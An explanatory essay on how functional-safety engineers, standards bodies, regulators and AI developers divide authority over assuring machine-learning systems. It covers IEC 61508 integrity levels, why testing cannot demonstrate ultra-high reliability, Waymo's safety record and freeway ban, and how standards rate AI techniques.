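# How safety-critical engineering communities divide authority over AI assurance

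## The communities involved and what authority means here

Assurance means using evidence and argument to justify confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety. Engineers in aviation, railways, car making and the chemical industry do this work with their own standards and vocabulary, and a new aircraft type does not carry passengers until the people responsible for approving it have accepted the result. Almost nobody else can check that result, so passengers, ministers and company directors trust the engineers' judgement because of who the engineers are and how they reached it. The engineers therefore have epistemic authority, which a person or body has when others accept their judgement about what is known, in this case about whether a system is safe enough.

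Machine learning challenges that authority in two ways. First, manufacturers want to put learned systems into vehicles and plant. These systems get their behaviour from training on data, while the established methods assume that engineers wrote the rules. Second, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have adopted some of the engineers' methods for products that no aviation or railway authority oversees. Researchers and auditors from outside the older industries have entered the field alongside these companies.

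### The engineers' vocabulary

A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), uses a washing machine as an example. The hazards are the rotating drum and the water. The hazardous event is someone opening the door while the drum turns, and the consequences range from a wet floor to crushed fingers. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for circumstances in which a system could contribute to harm.

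Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps electronic and software control systems from causing harm when they malfunction. It covers a sensor, controller and valve that together shut down a reactor, for example, but not a dike around a storage tank, even though the dike also makes the plant safer. The central text is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Committees have since derived standards from it for process plants, railways, cars and other sectors. Specialists define the field's scope somewhat differently. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) reproduces the IEC 61508 definition, which covers whatever part of overall safety "depends on the correct functioning" of safety-related systems and other risk reduction measures. Lundteigen finds that wording broad and vague, and substitutes a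 narrower definition about systems that respond to hazardous situations.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that engineers should start the safety case alongside the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service.

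*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual sequence for assuring a system such as an autopilot. Engineers describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the ways they fail. They write down what the autopilot must do, look for hazards in how it would interact with that environment, and turn those hazards into safety requirements. Then they check that the requirements deal with every hazard. They often have to go back and revise them, because a remedy can introduce new hazards (a fire suppression system in the electronics bay can itself fail). They specify how the system works only after this check, then build it and verify that it meets the requirements. An assurance case presents the whole argument to whoever has to grant permission to operate.

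According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, the step that checks the finished system against its requirements. The failures they know of were in the requirements and the thinking behind them. They cite the fatal crashes of Boeing 737s with the MCAS flight-control software, where nobody had properly addressed the possibility that a single angle-of-attack sensor would fail.

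### Who decides what

Day to day, functional-safety practitioners decide which hazards a plant or vehicle presents, which safety functions it needs and how reliable each must be. They also write guidance for one another, such as *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), which the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, published with funding from the UK defence laboratory. Its 17 contributors came from firms such as Thales, IBM and Dyson, from air traffic control and from the defence laboratory. Two were former safety inspectors, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

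Standards bodies decide what counts as accepted practice. They include the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and, in aviation, RTCA and SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Regulators have the legal power to approve or reject, but they take much of the technical content from the standards bodies' committees. *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains what it expects of developers, takes its definition of development assurance word for word from a EUROCAE document. In *AC 20-115D*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts RTCA's software document, DO-178C, as one way of showing compliance.

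Independent assessors, people or bodies separate from the developers, judge whether a system achieves the required safety. In functional safety these are often certification companies such as the German TÜV firms or exida. University centres don't approve anything, but they have authority on whether a method is sound, and methods that begin there can come into general use. Bloomfield, at City St George's in London, and Rushby, at the research institute SRI International, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at a doctoral training centre for safe AI at the University of York.

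The newer groups get their authority in other ways. AI developers know their models better than anyone outside can, and they decide whether to release them largely by frameworks they wrote themselves. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made safety cases part of theirs. Alignment researchers, whose authority does not rest on a licence or a standard, study whether advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People consult them on questions such as whether a model might deceive its testers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, which found a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and has outsized influence on policy. Outside auditors of frontier AI are newer still, whereas functional-safety assessors have had standards to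 certify against since the 1990s. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes accreditation standards for these auditors and an oversight body whose board would include many people from outside both the AI and the auditing industries.

### How safe is safe enough: SILs and DALs

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each setting how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously engineers must develop it. For functions that run continuously or are needed once a year or more, the measure of reliability is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last column below converts that rate into the average time between dangerous failures of one function.

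| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

For functions that are idle most of the time, such as an emergency shutdown, the measure is the probability that they fail when needed. Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a probability of 0.005, which falls in SIL 2. It may fail once in 200 demands, so if there is one demand a year, the accident it guards against should happen about once in 200 years. Some industries leave out SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic, but railway signalling uses it regularly.

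In aviation, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five classes by the severity of their consequences and limits the average probability per flight hour of each class. Each class has a matching development assurance level (DAL), from A for catastrophic failure conditions to E for those with no effect, as *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes.

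| DAL | Failure condition | Limit per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major: significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor: slightly reduced margins or more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
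| E | No effect on safety | none |

SIL 4 and DAL A mean different things, although 10⁻⁹ appears beside both. The SIL band applies to one safety function, whereas the aviation figure applies to a failure condition of the aircraft. The DAL itself is a grade of development rigour and has no failure rate of its own. The FAA intends its figures to supplement engineering judgement, and generally regards a calculation alone as insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

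Lundteigen gives a reason for having levels as well as target failure rates. A target rate does not tell an engineer which hardware layout, programming language or review procedure to use, and the calculation leaves out some kinds of failure. Levels fill these gaps by prescribing work, with more and stricter work at higher levels. People had to decide what kind of work each level requires, and how much, without a measurement that settled the question. A good deal of the authority in safety engineering lies in making that decision.

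### What a learned system changes

The prescribed work assumes a specification. Nobody can write down completely what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so developers train a model on labelled images instead. Lundteigen says the training data give the specification implicitly. Engineers can still set targets. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives performance figures that a learned component must reach so long as its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. These targets limit how often the component may be wrong but don't specify what it should do with any particular image. The difference from ordinary software is partly one of degree, since specifications are incomplete there too. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, points out that much of what designers and clients want is never written down, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical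 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements scattered across regulations, incident reports and people's unspoken expectations.

Without a complete specification, engineers also lose the trace from requirement to code. Lundteigen gives a conventional example that starts from the requirement that the software shall trip (shut down) the reactor on high pressure. The architecture assigns the logic to a particular safety controller. The detailed design names the pressure transmitter, PT-101, and its place in the hardware (card 2, channel 5), and does the same for the valve at the other end. A reviewer can trace the requirement to specific hardware connections and back. A trained neural network has no such path, because no reviewer can point to which of its perhaps millions of numerical weights mean "stop for pedestrians". This looks more like a difference in kind. Verification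 in the older sense depends on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

That leaves testing, but engineers lack a clear measure of coverage. Programmers of conventional software can count the statements and branches that their tests have exercised, and they know to keep testing if the count is low. In a typical neural network, almost every input passes through the same arithmetic, so a handful of images exercises nearly all the code, and engineers can learn nothing from the count about the images they haven't tried. When Egawa and Mariani presented a draft ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety in 2022, their slides included the question "How to determine when verification is complete?" Two years later, the IET group still found no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with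 AI, and the brief entry on AI in IEC 61508 does not supply them.

Judging by the accident record, verification has served aviation well, but it is also the step that machine learning weakens most directly. General-purpose models make the earlier steps harder too, because their developers do not know where customers will use them. Whoever builds the application must therefore describe the environment and analyze the hazards, which were already the parts of the process most prone to failure.

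### Three ideas from sociology

The sociologist Andrew Abbott used the word jurisdiction for a profession's hold over a kind of task, and argued that professions compete for it. Industrial shutdown logic is an example. Until the 1980s, engineers built it from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety professionals doubted that anyone should use them for safety, because software was less transparent than relays, harder to verify and too easy to change, and its faults could go unnoticed for years. These objections were reasonable, and people now raise much the same ones about learned systems. The dispute was also about whose expertise should decide, because judging software takes different skills from judging relays. IEC 61508 settled the matter by specifying how engineers could use the new technology and what they had to show.

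Groups competing for a task often describe the problem differently. Shaw retells a case from Colombia in which experts saw malnutrition in the same population as a problem of diet, farming, sanitation or poverty, depending on their training.

Boundary work is Thomas Gieryn's term for a group's efforts to defend its authority by distinguishing its own knowledge from that of outsiders. Groups do much of this through definitions. Bloomfield and Rushby, who introduce themselves as outsiders to AI, reserve "safety" for the harm a system may do to its environment, and remark that AI researchers use the word for a much wider range of harms. Feakins and colleagues, in a dispute with alignment researchers over method, call the frontier developers' version "alignment safety cases" to distinguish it from their own. AI safety researchers draw boundaries too. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) presents evidence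 that these researchers, who would probably agree that their field covers any work on preventing harm from AI, often treat some of that work as marginal or as not AI safety at all. None of this implies bad faith, since a boundary can protect an important distinction, and engineers have good reasons for wanting "hazard" to have a single meaning.

Donald MacKenzie's idea of the certainty trough, which draws on his history of nuclear missile guidance, describes how doubt about a technology varies with people's distance from it (MacKenzie 1998, *The Certainty Trough*). Those who make a technology know its weak points and have moderate doubts. People far from it, or committed to a rival, have strong doubts. Those who rely on the technology or manage it without doing the technical work have the least doubt. In the missile case, the guidance specialists knew how much judgement went into the accuracy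 figures, while officials one step removed took them as given. The reading-group post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) recounts that Barry Goldwater, a more distant doubter, attacked the missiles' supposed accuracy in his 1964 presidential campaign. The trough is a sketch from historical work and may not fit AI assurance. It suggests looking for the least doubt among customers who buy on the strength of a certificate and officials who rely on a standard without having seen the arguments behind it.

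### What would count as helping or hindering

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI assurance might address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public and other stakeholders. These failures suggest three of the four conditions under which a division of authority helps scrutiny. Some group must have both the duty and the knowledge to look for new hazards, its methods must be able in principle to produce findings against the system, and outsiders must be able to see enough of the argument to challenge it. The fourth condition, which is not covered by their list, is that an unwelcome finding can change a design or delay a release.

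Divided authority hinders scrutiny when no group addresses a hazard because each assumes another is responsible for it, or when engineers spend their effort on a required technique that reveals little about a learned component. It also hinders scrutiny when people rely on a certificate for something the assessor never examined, or dismiss an objection because of who raised it.

Delay alone doesn't count for or against a group. Doubts about programmable controllers held back equipment with better fault diagnosis, but they also led the industry to work out how to verify software. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the record shows why one group caught a hazard, or missed one that another group had already pointed out. A group's own statements about the value of its methods deserve much less weight, since every group makes them.

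## Why testing alone cannot show that a critical system is safe

If a safety function is allowed to fail once every few years, engineers can run it on a test bench and count the failures to see whether it meets its target. They cannot do this for the strictest targets because the test would take thousands of years, which is why the field relies so heavily on expert judgement.

### How long a failure-free test must last

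Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of r failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt), which shrinks as t grows. A tester who wants to claim a rate below r starts by supposing that the claim is false and the true rate is r or worse. A system that bad would survive t hours with a probability of at most e^(−rt). The tester wants this probability to be no more than 1 − C, where C is the required confidence. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives the length of the test:

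t = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95% confidence that a system meets a target failure rate, a tester must run it without failure for a time equal to −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by that rate. For aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, that is about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
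|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These figures are best cases because they assume that the test produces no failures. A single failure raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in service, that the testers notice every wrong output, and that nobody changes the design afterwards.

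*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), by two NASA engineers, considers a slightly stricter case, in which a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies. They found an exception for systems that take only one input a day in service. If testers can feed such a system an input every tenth of a second, the one-copy test takes about 16 months. Flight-control software already handles ten or more inputs a second in service, so testing it at that rate would not shorten the wait.

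Software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian statistics to estimate how long a system is likely to keep working once it has passed a test (*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993). In Bayesian statistics, an observer revises a prior belief as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior view of the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀ this is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has only an even chance of surviving another thousand. The observer can be 99% confident only that it will survive about the next ten.

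An observer with a prior view can claim more, but for extreme targets the claim rests almost entirely on that view. In one of their examples, somebody who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. A dispute about whether such a system is safe enough is therefore largely a dispute about whose prior belief to accept, and on what grounds.

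### Repairs, duplicate programs and proofs

Engineers fix the bugs they find, so a program should become more reliable during testing. Statisticians have built "reliability growth" models to predict by how much. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program from an earlier experiment. Its chance of failing on any given input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% as the experimenters removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of these would take more than 300,000 years.

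Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that almost never appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failure.

Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and compare the outputs. If two versions each failed independently on one input in 10,000, both would fail on one in 100 million. Experiments found an improvement, but a much smaller one, partly because programmers make similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Measuring how often two particular versions fail together would require the same long test that engineers were trying to avoid.

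Mathematical proof can cover every input, including those nobody would think to test. But it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. This is a serious limitation in aviation, where the accidents Bloomfield and Rushby know of came from mistaken requirements.

### What engineers rely on instead

The committee behind DO-178, the aviation software document, considered setting failure probabilities for software but left them out because it concluded that no available method gave results it could trust at the level required. The document describes good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this position, writing that the regulator requires a very low failure probability that nobody can prove, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They also argued that aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit,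 which at the time excluded software faults, should cover design errors too, because it was derived from the total risk to passengers.

IEC 61508 gives statistical methods somewhat more support. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, but states elsewhere that it will be very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. In practice, engineers under both regimes rely on the quality of the development process.

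Littlewood and Strigini give a simple estimate of how much a process's track record can prove. If a method has produced n successes in n projects, and the observer began with no view of it, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has confirmed the earlier successes. Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still had no common view of what following the practices for a given SIL allows anyone to claim about the finished system.

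Engineers therefore base the safety argument on several kinds of evidence, such as test results, the developer's experience, design reviews and a separate device that will step in if the software fails. Each adds something, but how much they add together is mostly a matter of judgement, and Littlewood and Strigini found that even a rigorous combination would fall well short of the highest targets. Regulators rely on trust in people for the rest. They accept the argument partly because engineers with a good record have made it, and in aviation they delegate some approvals to specialists employed by the manufacturers.

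British nuclear regulators chose to require less of software. In draft guidance from 1991, they told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate mechanisms. Testing can feasibly show that software meets a target of that size, since the same formula gives about 30,000 failure-free demands. There has nonetheless been pressure for stricter figures. The Sizewell B reactor's protection system needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and by 2011 the proposed design for its successors called for 10⁻⁹.

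Engineers disagree about what to conclude from this. Some whom Littlewood and Strigini respect want to stop using probabilities for design faults, because they think the numbers encourage self-delusion. Others defend DO-178 on the grounds that 10⁻⁹ is impossible to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that nobody can say which practices give better assurance without asking how often the resulting systems will cause accidents, which is a question about probability. They seem right, but the data needed to answer that question are missing, and they complain that the industry has hardly tried to collect them. For instance, nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

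They also reject the fixed limits on testing that other writers attribute to them. What testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

### Why airliners are safe anyway

Airliners seem to achieve a level of reliability that nobody can demonstrate in advance, which the sociologist John Downer calls the aviation paradox. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) argues that every test and model rests on assumptions that might be wrong, so even a rigorous assessment can miss errors. On his account, airliners are safe mainly because their designs change slowly and airlines fly them in great numbers. A new model inherits most of its features from older ones whose weaknesses have already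 been found in service, often through accidents. People credit formal assessment with reliability that comes largely from this experience. If he is right, the makers of a novel design cannot match aviation's record by copying its assessments. Downer extends this doubt to technologies such as nuclear reactors.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar mechanism, with reservations. Reinforcing one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part not built to bear it. In some large software systems, repairs eventually become as likely to do harm as good.

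Service experience also has arithmetic limits. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. If a particular catastrophic failure never happens in that time, the formula gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 30 times the permitted rate. To get closer, engineers have to count experience with related designs, and someone must decide how similar those designs are. For software, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity.

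Downer's critics can argue that new software enters service with no experience to protect passengers, so if assessment contributed little, some of this software should have caused accidents early on. Fly-by-wire controls were once new, yet verification in aviation has kept its clean accident record. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the industry managed this with fairly simple methods, mostly code review, static analysis (automated checking of the code without running it) and testing.

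This record has a plausible explanation. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini observe that good practice aims to remove every bug, so following it is evidence that a program has no faults. They call this evidence for the "probability of perfection". A program without dangerous faults will not fail dangerously however long it runs. If assessors are justifiably 90% sure that a program has none, the chance that it causes a catastrophe during the life of the fleet of 1,000 aircraft is at most 10%. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour implies about the same chance for that fleet. People might reasonably reach 90% confidence from a good process and a good record, whereas no feasible test could establish the failure rate directly.

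This is good evidence against the view that assessment adds little to conventional software. It does not show how much credit assessment deserves, because airliners have also benefited from cautious design. It also covers only faults in implementing the requirements. The assessment of the MCAS software missed the hazard, even though the software was a modification to a long-established aircraft.

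The answer mostly fails for learned systems. The developers of a pedestrian detector already know that it gets some images wrong, so they cannot claim to be 90% sure that it has no faults. They have to argue about how often it fails and whether the rest of the vehicle can cope, so they again need long tests to estimate failure rates.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a less demanding benchmark than airliners because human drivers crash fairly often. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, as RAND Corporation researchers calculated in 2016. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Some other claims about deaths and injuries would take hundreds of billions of miles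 to test, and Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven almost exactly RAND's distance, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the robotaxis were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injury and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000, and three crashes causing serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58.

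Chance cannot account for a gap of that size, because a count of three fits an underlying average of at most about nine. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where Waymo operates.

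However, Waymo has not passed RAND's test, which requires a record without deaths. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries because it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance, so even a record without deaths would barely be distinguishable from average driving. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and somebody would have to decide which deaths count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes how a car in Dallas struck a man in August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A tally of all deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars would include his.

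Many versions of the software also contributed to the mileage. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo pools its releases because splitting them would leave too little data for each, and it points out that researchers have long done the same with features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it provides much weaker evidence about the release now on the road. If one version had driven 20 million miles without a death, the formula would rule out only a death rate above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human figure.

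Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, but its published comparison covers only surface streets because it has driven too little on freeways for a statistical result. In May 2026, incidents at construction zones led to a first restriction and a nationwide pause in freeway rides. The company then recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they might drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from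 freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so none of these events would appear in its injury statistics. Crash records measure past harm, and a car can drive into a closed lane many times before it meets a road crew. The three cars at Burlingame also illustrate a weakness in counting fleet miles as though each car were a separate driver. Cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, so a fault that rarely matters in ordinary traffic can affect many of them at once. The problem returned after the summer's corrections, as Littlewood and Strigini warned could happen, because a few months of driving could not establish that the repair had worked.

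Waymo says it decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using its own approval guidelines and a safety case. It does not claim that its crash data show this. The California regulator reached a different judgement about freeways, based on a few incidents, and restricted Waymo's driving there. The restriction will stay until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards, which more miles on city streets will not show.

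## How standards rate techniques and where machine learning falls

No feasible test can show that software meets the strictest targets, so functional-safety committees use technique tables to grade how engineers develop it. Each row names a method, each column is a SIL, and each cell holds a rating: mandatory (M), highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation (—) or not recommended (NR). The rows below come from several tables in IEC 61508. The first three follow Lundteigen, and the ratings in the last follow *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 Analog Devices blog post by one of the chip maker's engineers.

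| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly typed programming language (the compiler checks how the program uses each variable) | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Checking error-prone parts of the language | — | — | HR | HR |
| Semi-formal methods, such as logic diagrams | — | R | R | R |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | — | NR | NR | NR |

Developers can leave out a highly recommended technique, or use one that is not recommended, but they should record their reasons during safety planning and agree on them with the assessor. Some tables also grade the effort required. For example, documenting each step of development is mandatory at all four levels, but the required effort is low at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4.

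Few engineers argue these points from scratch, because a committee's opinion of a technique reaches plant engineers through manuals and software that they can hardly dispute. Lundteigen explains that manufacturers write manuals that set out the methods for their own products, and a third-party assessor certifies that the manuals meet IEC 61508. The manual for one of ABB's safety controllers allows engineers to program in function block diagrams up to SIL 3, but in sequential function charts only up to SIL 2. ABB's engineering software checks some of the manual's rules automatically, and certain violations block the program from loading onto the controller.

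### The AI entry in IEC 61508

The AI row belongs to Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3, which covers software architecture. Its full wording is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), India's unaltered edition of an ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety, lists the table's rows. The neighbouring rows include retrying a failed operation, graceful degradation (keeping the essential functions going when others fail) and dynamic reconfiguration. All of these are ways for a running system to cope with faults. If the AI row is read literally, the committee advised against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A neural network that detects pedestrians does not correct faults, so the row does not cover it.

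Many readers apply the row to AI in general rather than only to fault correction. The engineer at Analog Devices concluded that IEC 61508 does not recommend any use of AI above SIL 1, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the row in the same way. Lundteigen goes further and tells students that the 2010 edition, which is still current, does not permit AI at all. That reading turns advice that a developer can override into a prohibition. By contrast, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of a German occupational safety institute, wrote in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* (2022) that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on AI.

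The broad reading has a sensible basis. An annex to IEC 61508-3 links each technique to the properties that the finished software should have. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists the properties at risk for the AI row, which include correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. Those concerns apply to a pedestrian detector at least as strongly as to fault correction. The detector would also have difficulty meeting rows that never mention AI, such as those on coding standards.

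An assessor who cites the AI row to reject a neural network at SIL 3 is therefore probably right to reject it, even though the row doesn't cover it. But by relying on the row, the assessor need not explain which property the network lacks, so the developer doesn't learn how to fix it.

Readers also disagree about what it means when a standard does not rate a technique. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, has no row for AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* infers that carmakers are allowed to use AI, because an unrated technique cannot be "not recommended". The Analog Devices engineer inferred that carmakers should in theory fall back on the advice in IEC 61508, but remarked that they seemed to be using AI widely anyway.

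When Steimers and Bömer wrote in 2022, the committee revising IEC 61508 had no plans to cover AI. By 2024 the row was under review for future editions, in line with the work of the ISO/IEC group on AI.

### Which car-software methods carry over

ISO 26262 grades risk by automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. Its tables mark a method as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither (o). For example, running independent copies of a function in parallel has no recommendation at ASIL A and B, is recommended at C and is highly recommended at D. The scale has no mark against a method, so the committee could not have rated machine learning as "not recommended". Many of the listed methods, however, make no sense for a trained model.

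In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) assessed whether the standard's software techniques apply to machine learning. The standard's part on software lists 75 techniques, including 34 for individual software units. They judged that about 40% of the 34, or roughly 14, do not apply at all to a unit that engineers have trained instead of programmed. One example is the rule against using the same variable name for more than one purpose, which has no counterpart in a neural network. Other techniques would work after some adaptation, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers step through the code together.

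Many other techniques carried over unchanged. Most of these were black-box techniques, which use only inputs and outputs and so work however the unit was built. A few techniques that involve the unit's internals also carried over. One is fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce faults to see how the unit responds. They can do this to a neural network by breaking links or changing weights at random. But most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over were relevant to the lower ASILs, so developers have the least help at the higher ASILs, where the risks are greatest.

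These figures depend on Salay and colleagues' judgement of each technique and describe the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011. They also assume that engineers use machine learning only inside separate units and connect those units with ordinary code. Some experimental cars have used one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network has no stable units for the techniques to apply to, because retraining can rearrange its internal structure. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage this design.

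The annex to the report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards goes through the tables of IEC 61508-3 in the same way, but it is about the parts of an AI system that existing standards can already handle. These include the software libraries that run a neural network, which are ordinary code. The annex therefore marks many rows "applicable", a result that seems much more favourable but is compatible with the earlier finding. Where the drafters comment on the trained model itself, they call coding standards "very difficult" to apply and say that formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system.

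Salay and colleagues proposed rewriting the tables around the purpose of each technique. The rule about variable names is meant to help people understand the program and notice its bugs, so the committee could instead require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let developers of neural networks find their own. This would also remove a bias towards languages such as C and Java. But assessors would have more work, because checking for reused variable names is easier than deciding which ways of making a neural network clearer count as accepted. Much of the committee's authority would pass to the assessors who make that decision and the researchers who advise them. ISO (2024) has since addressed how ISO 26262 applies to AI in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

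### The railway standard and its amendment

Row 13 of Table A.3 in EN 50716, the 2023 European standard for railway software, lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", with no mention of fault correction. The railway committee thus made explicit the broad meaning that other engineers had read into IEC 61508. At Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1, the table makes no recommendation for or against these techniques.

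In April 2026 the committee, part of the European standards body CENELEC, circulated a draft amendment on AI. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces the draft and the committee's reasons. The committee wanted to correct users' misunderstandings of the provisions on AI. It considered less restrictive provisions premature because standards for verifying and validating AI in safety-critical fields are still too immature to refer to. It also argued that clarifying the text without adding requirements would leave developers free to explore AI where this is safe.

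The amendment therefore adds no new technical requirements, and in row 13 it changes only a cross-reference. Most of the new material is guidance on using AI during development, including generative AI that writes code from descriptions in ordinary language, drafts test cases from requirements or produces documentation.

The committee's amendment would leave the ratings the same but clarify that Table A.3 is meant for the architecture of functions that run on the railway, and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. This could make a considerable difference, because under the present text a cautious assessor might cite row 13 against a company that uses a language model to help write signalling software. The clarification would remove that objection.

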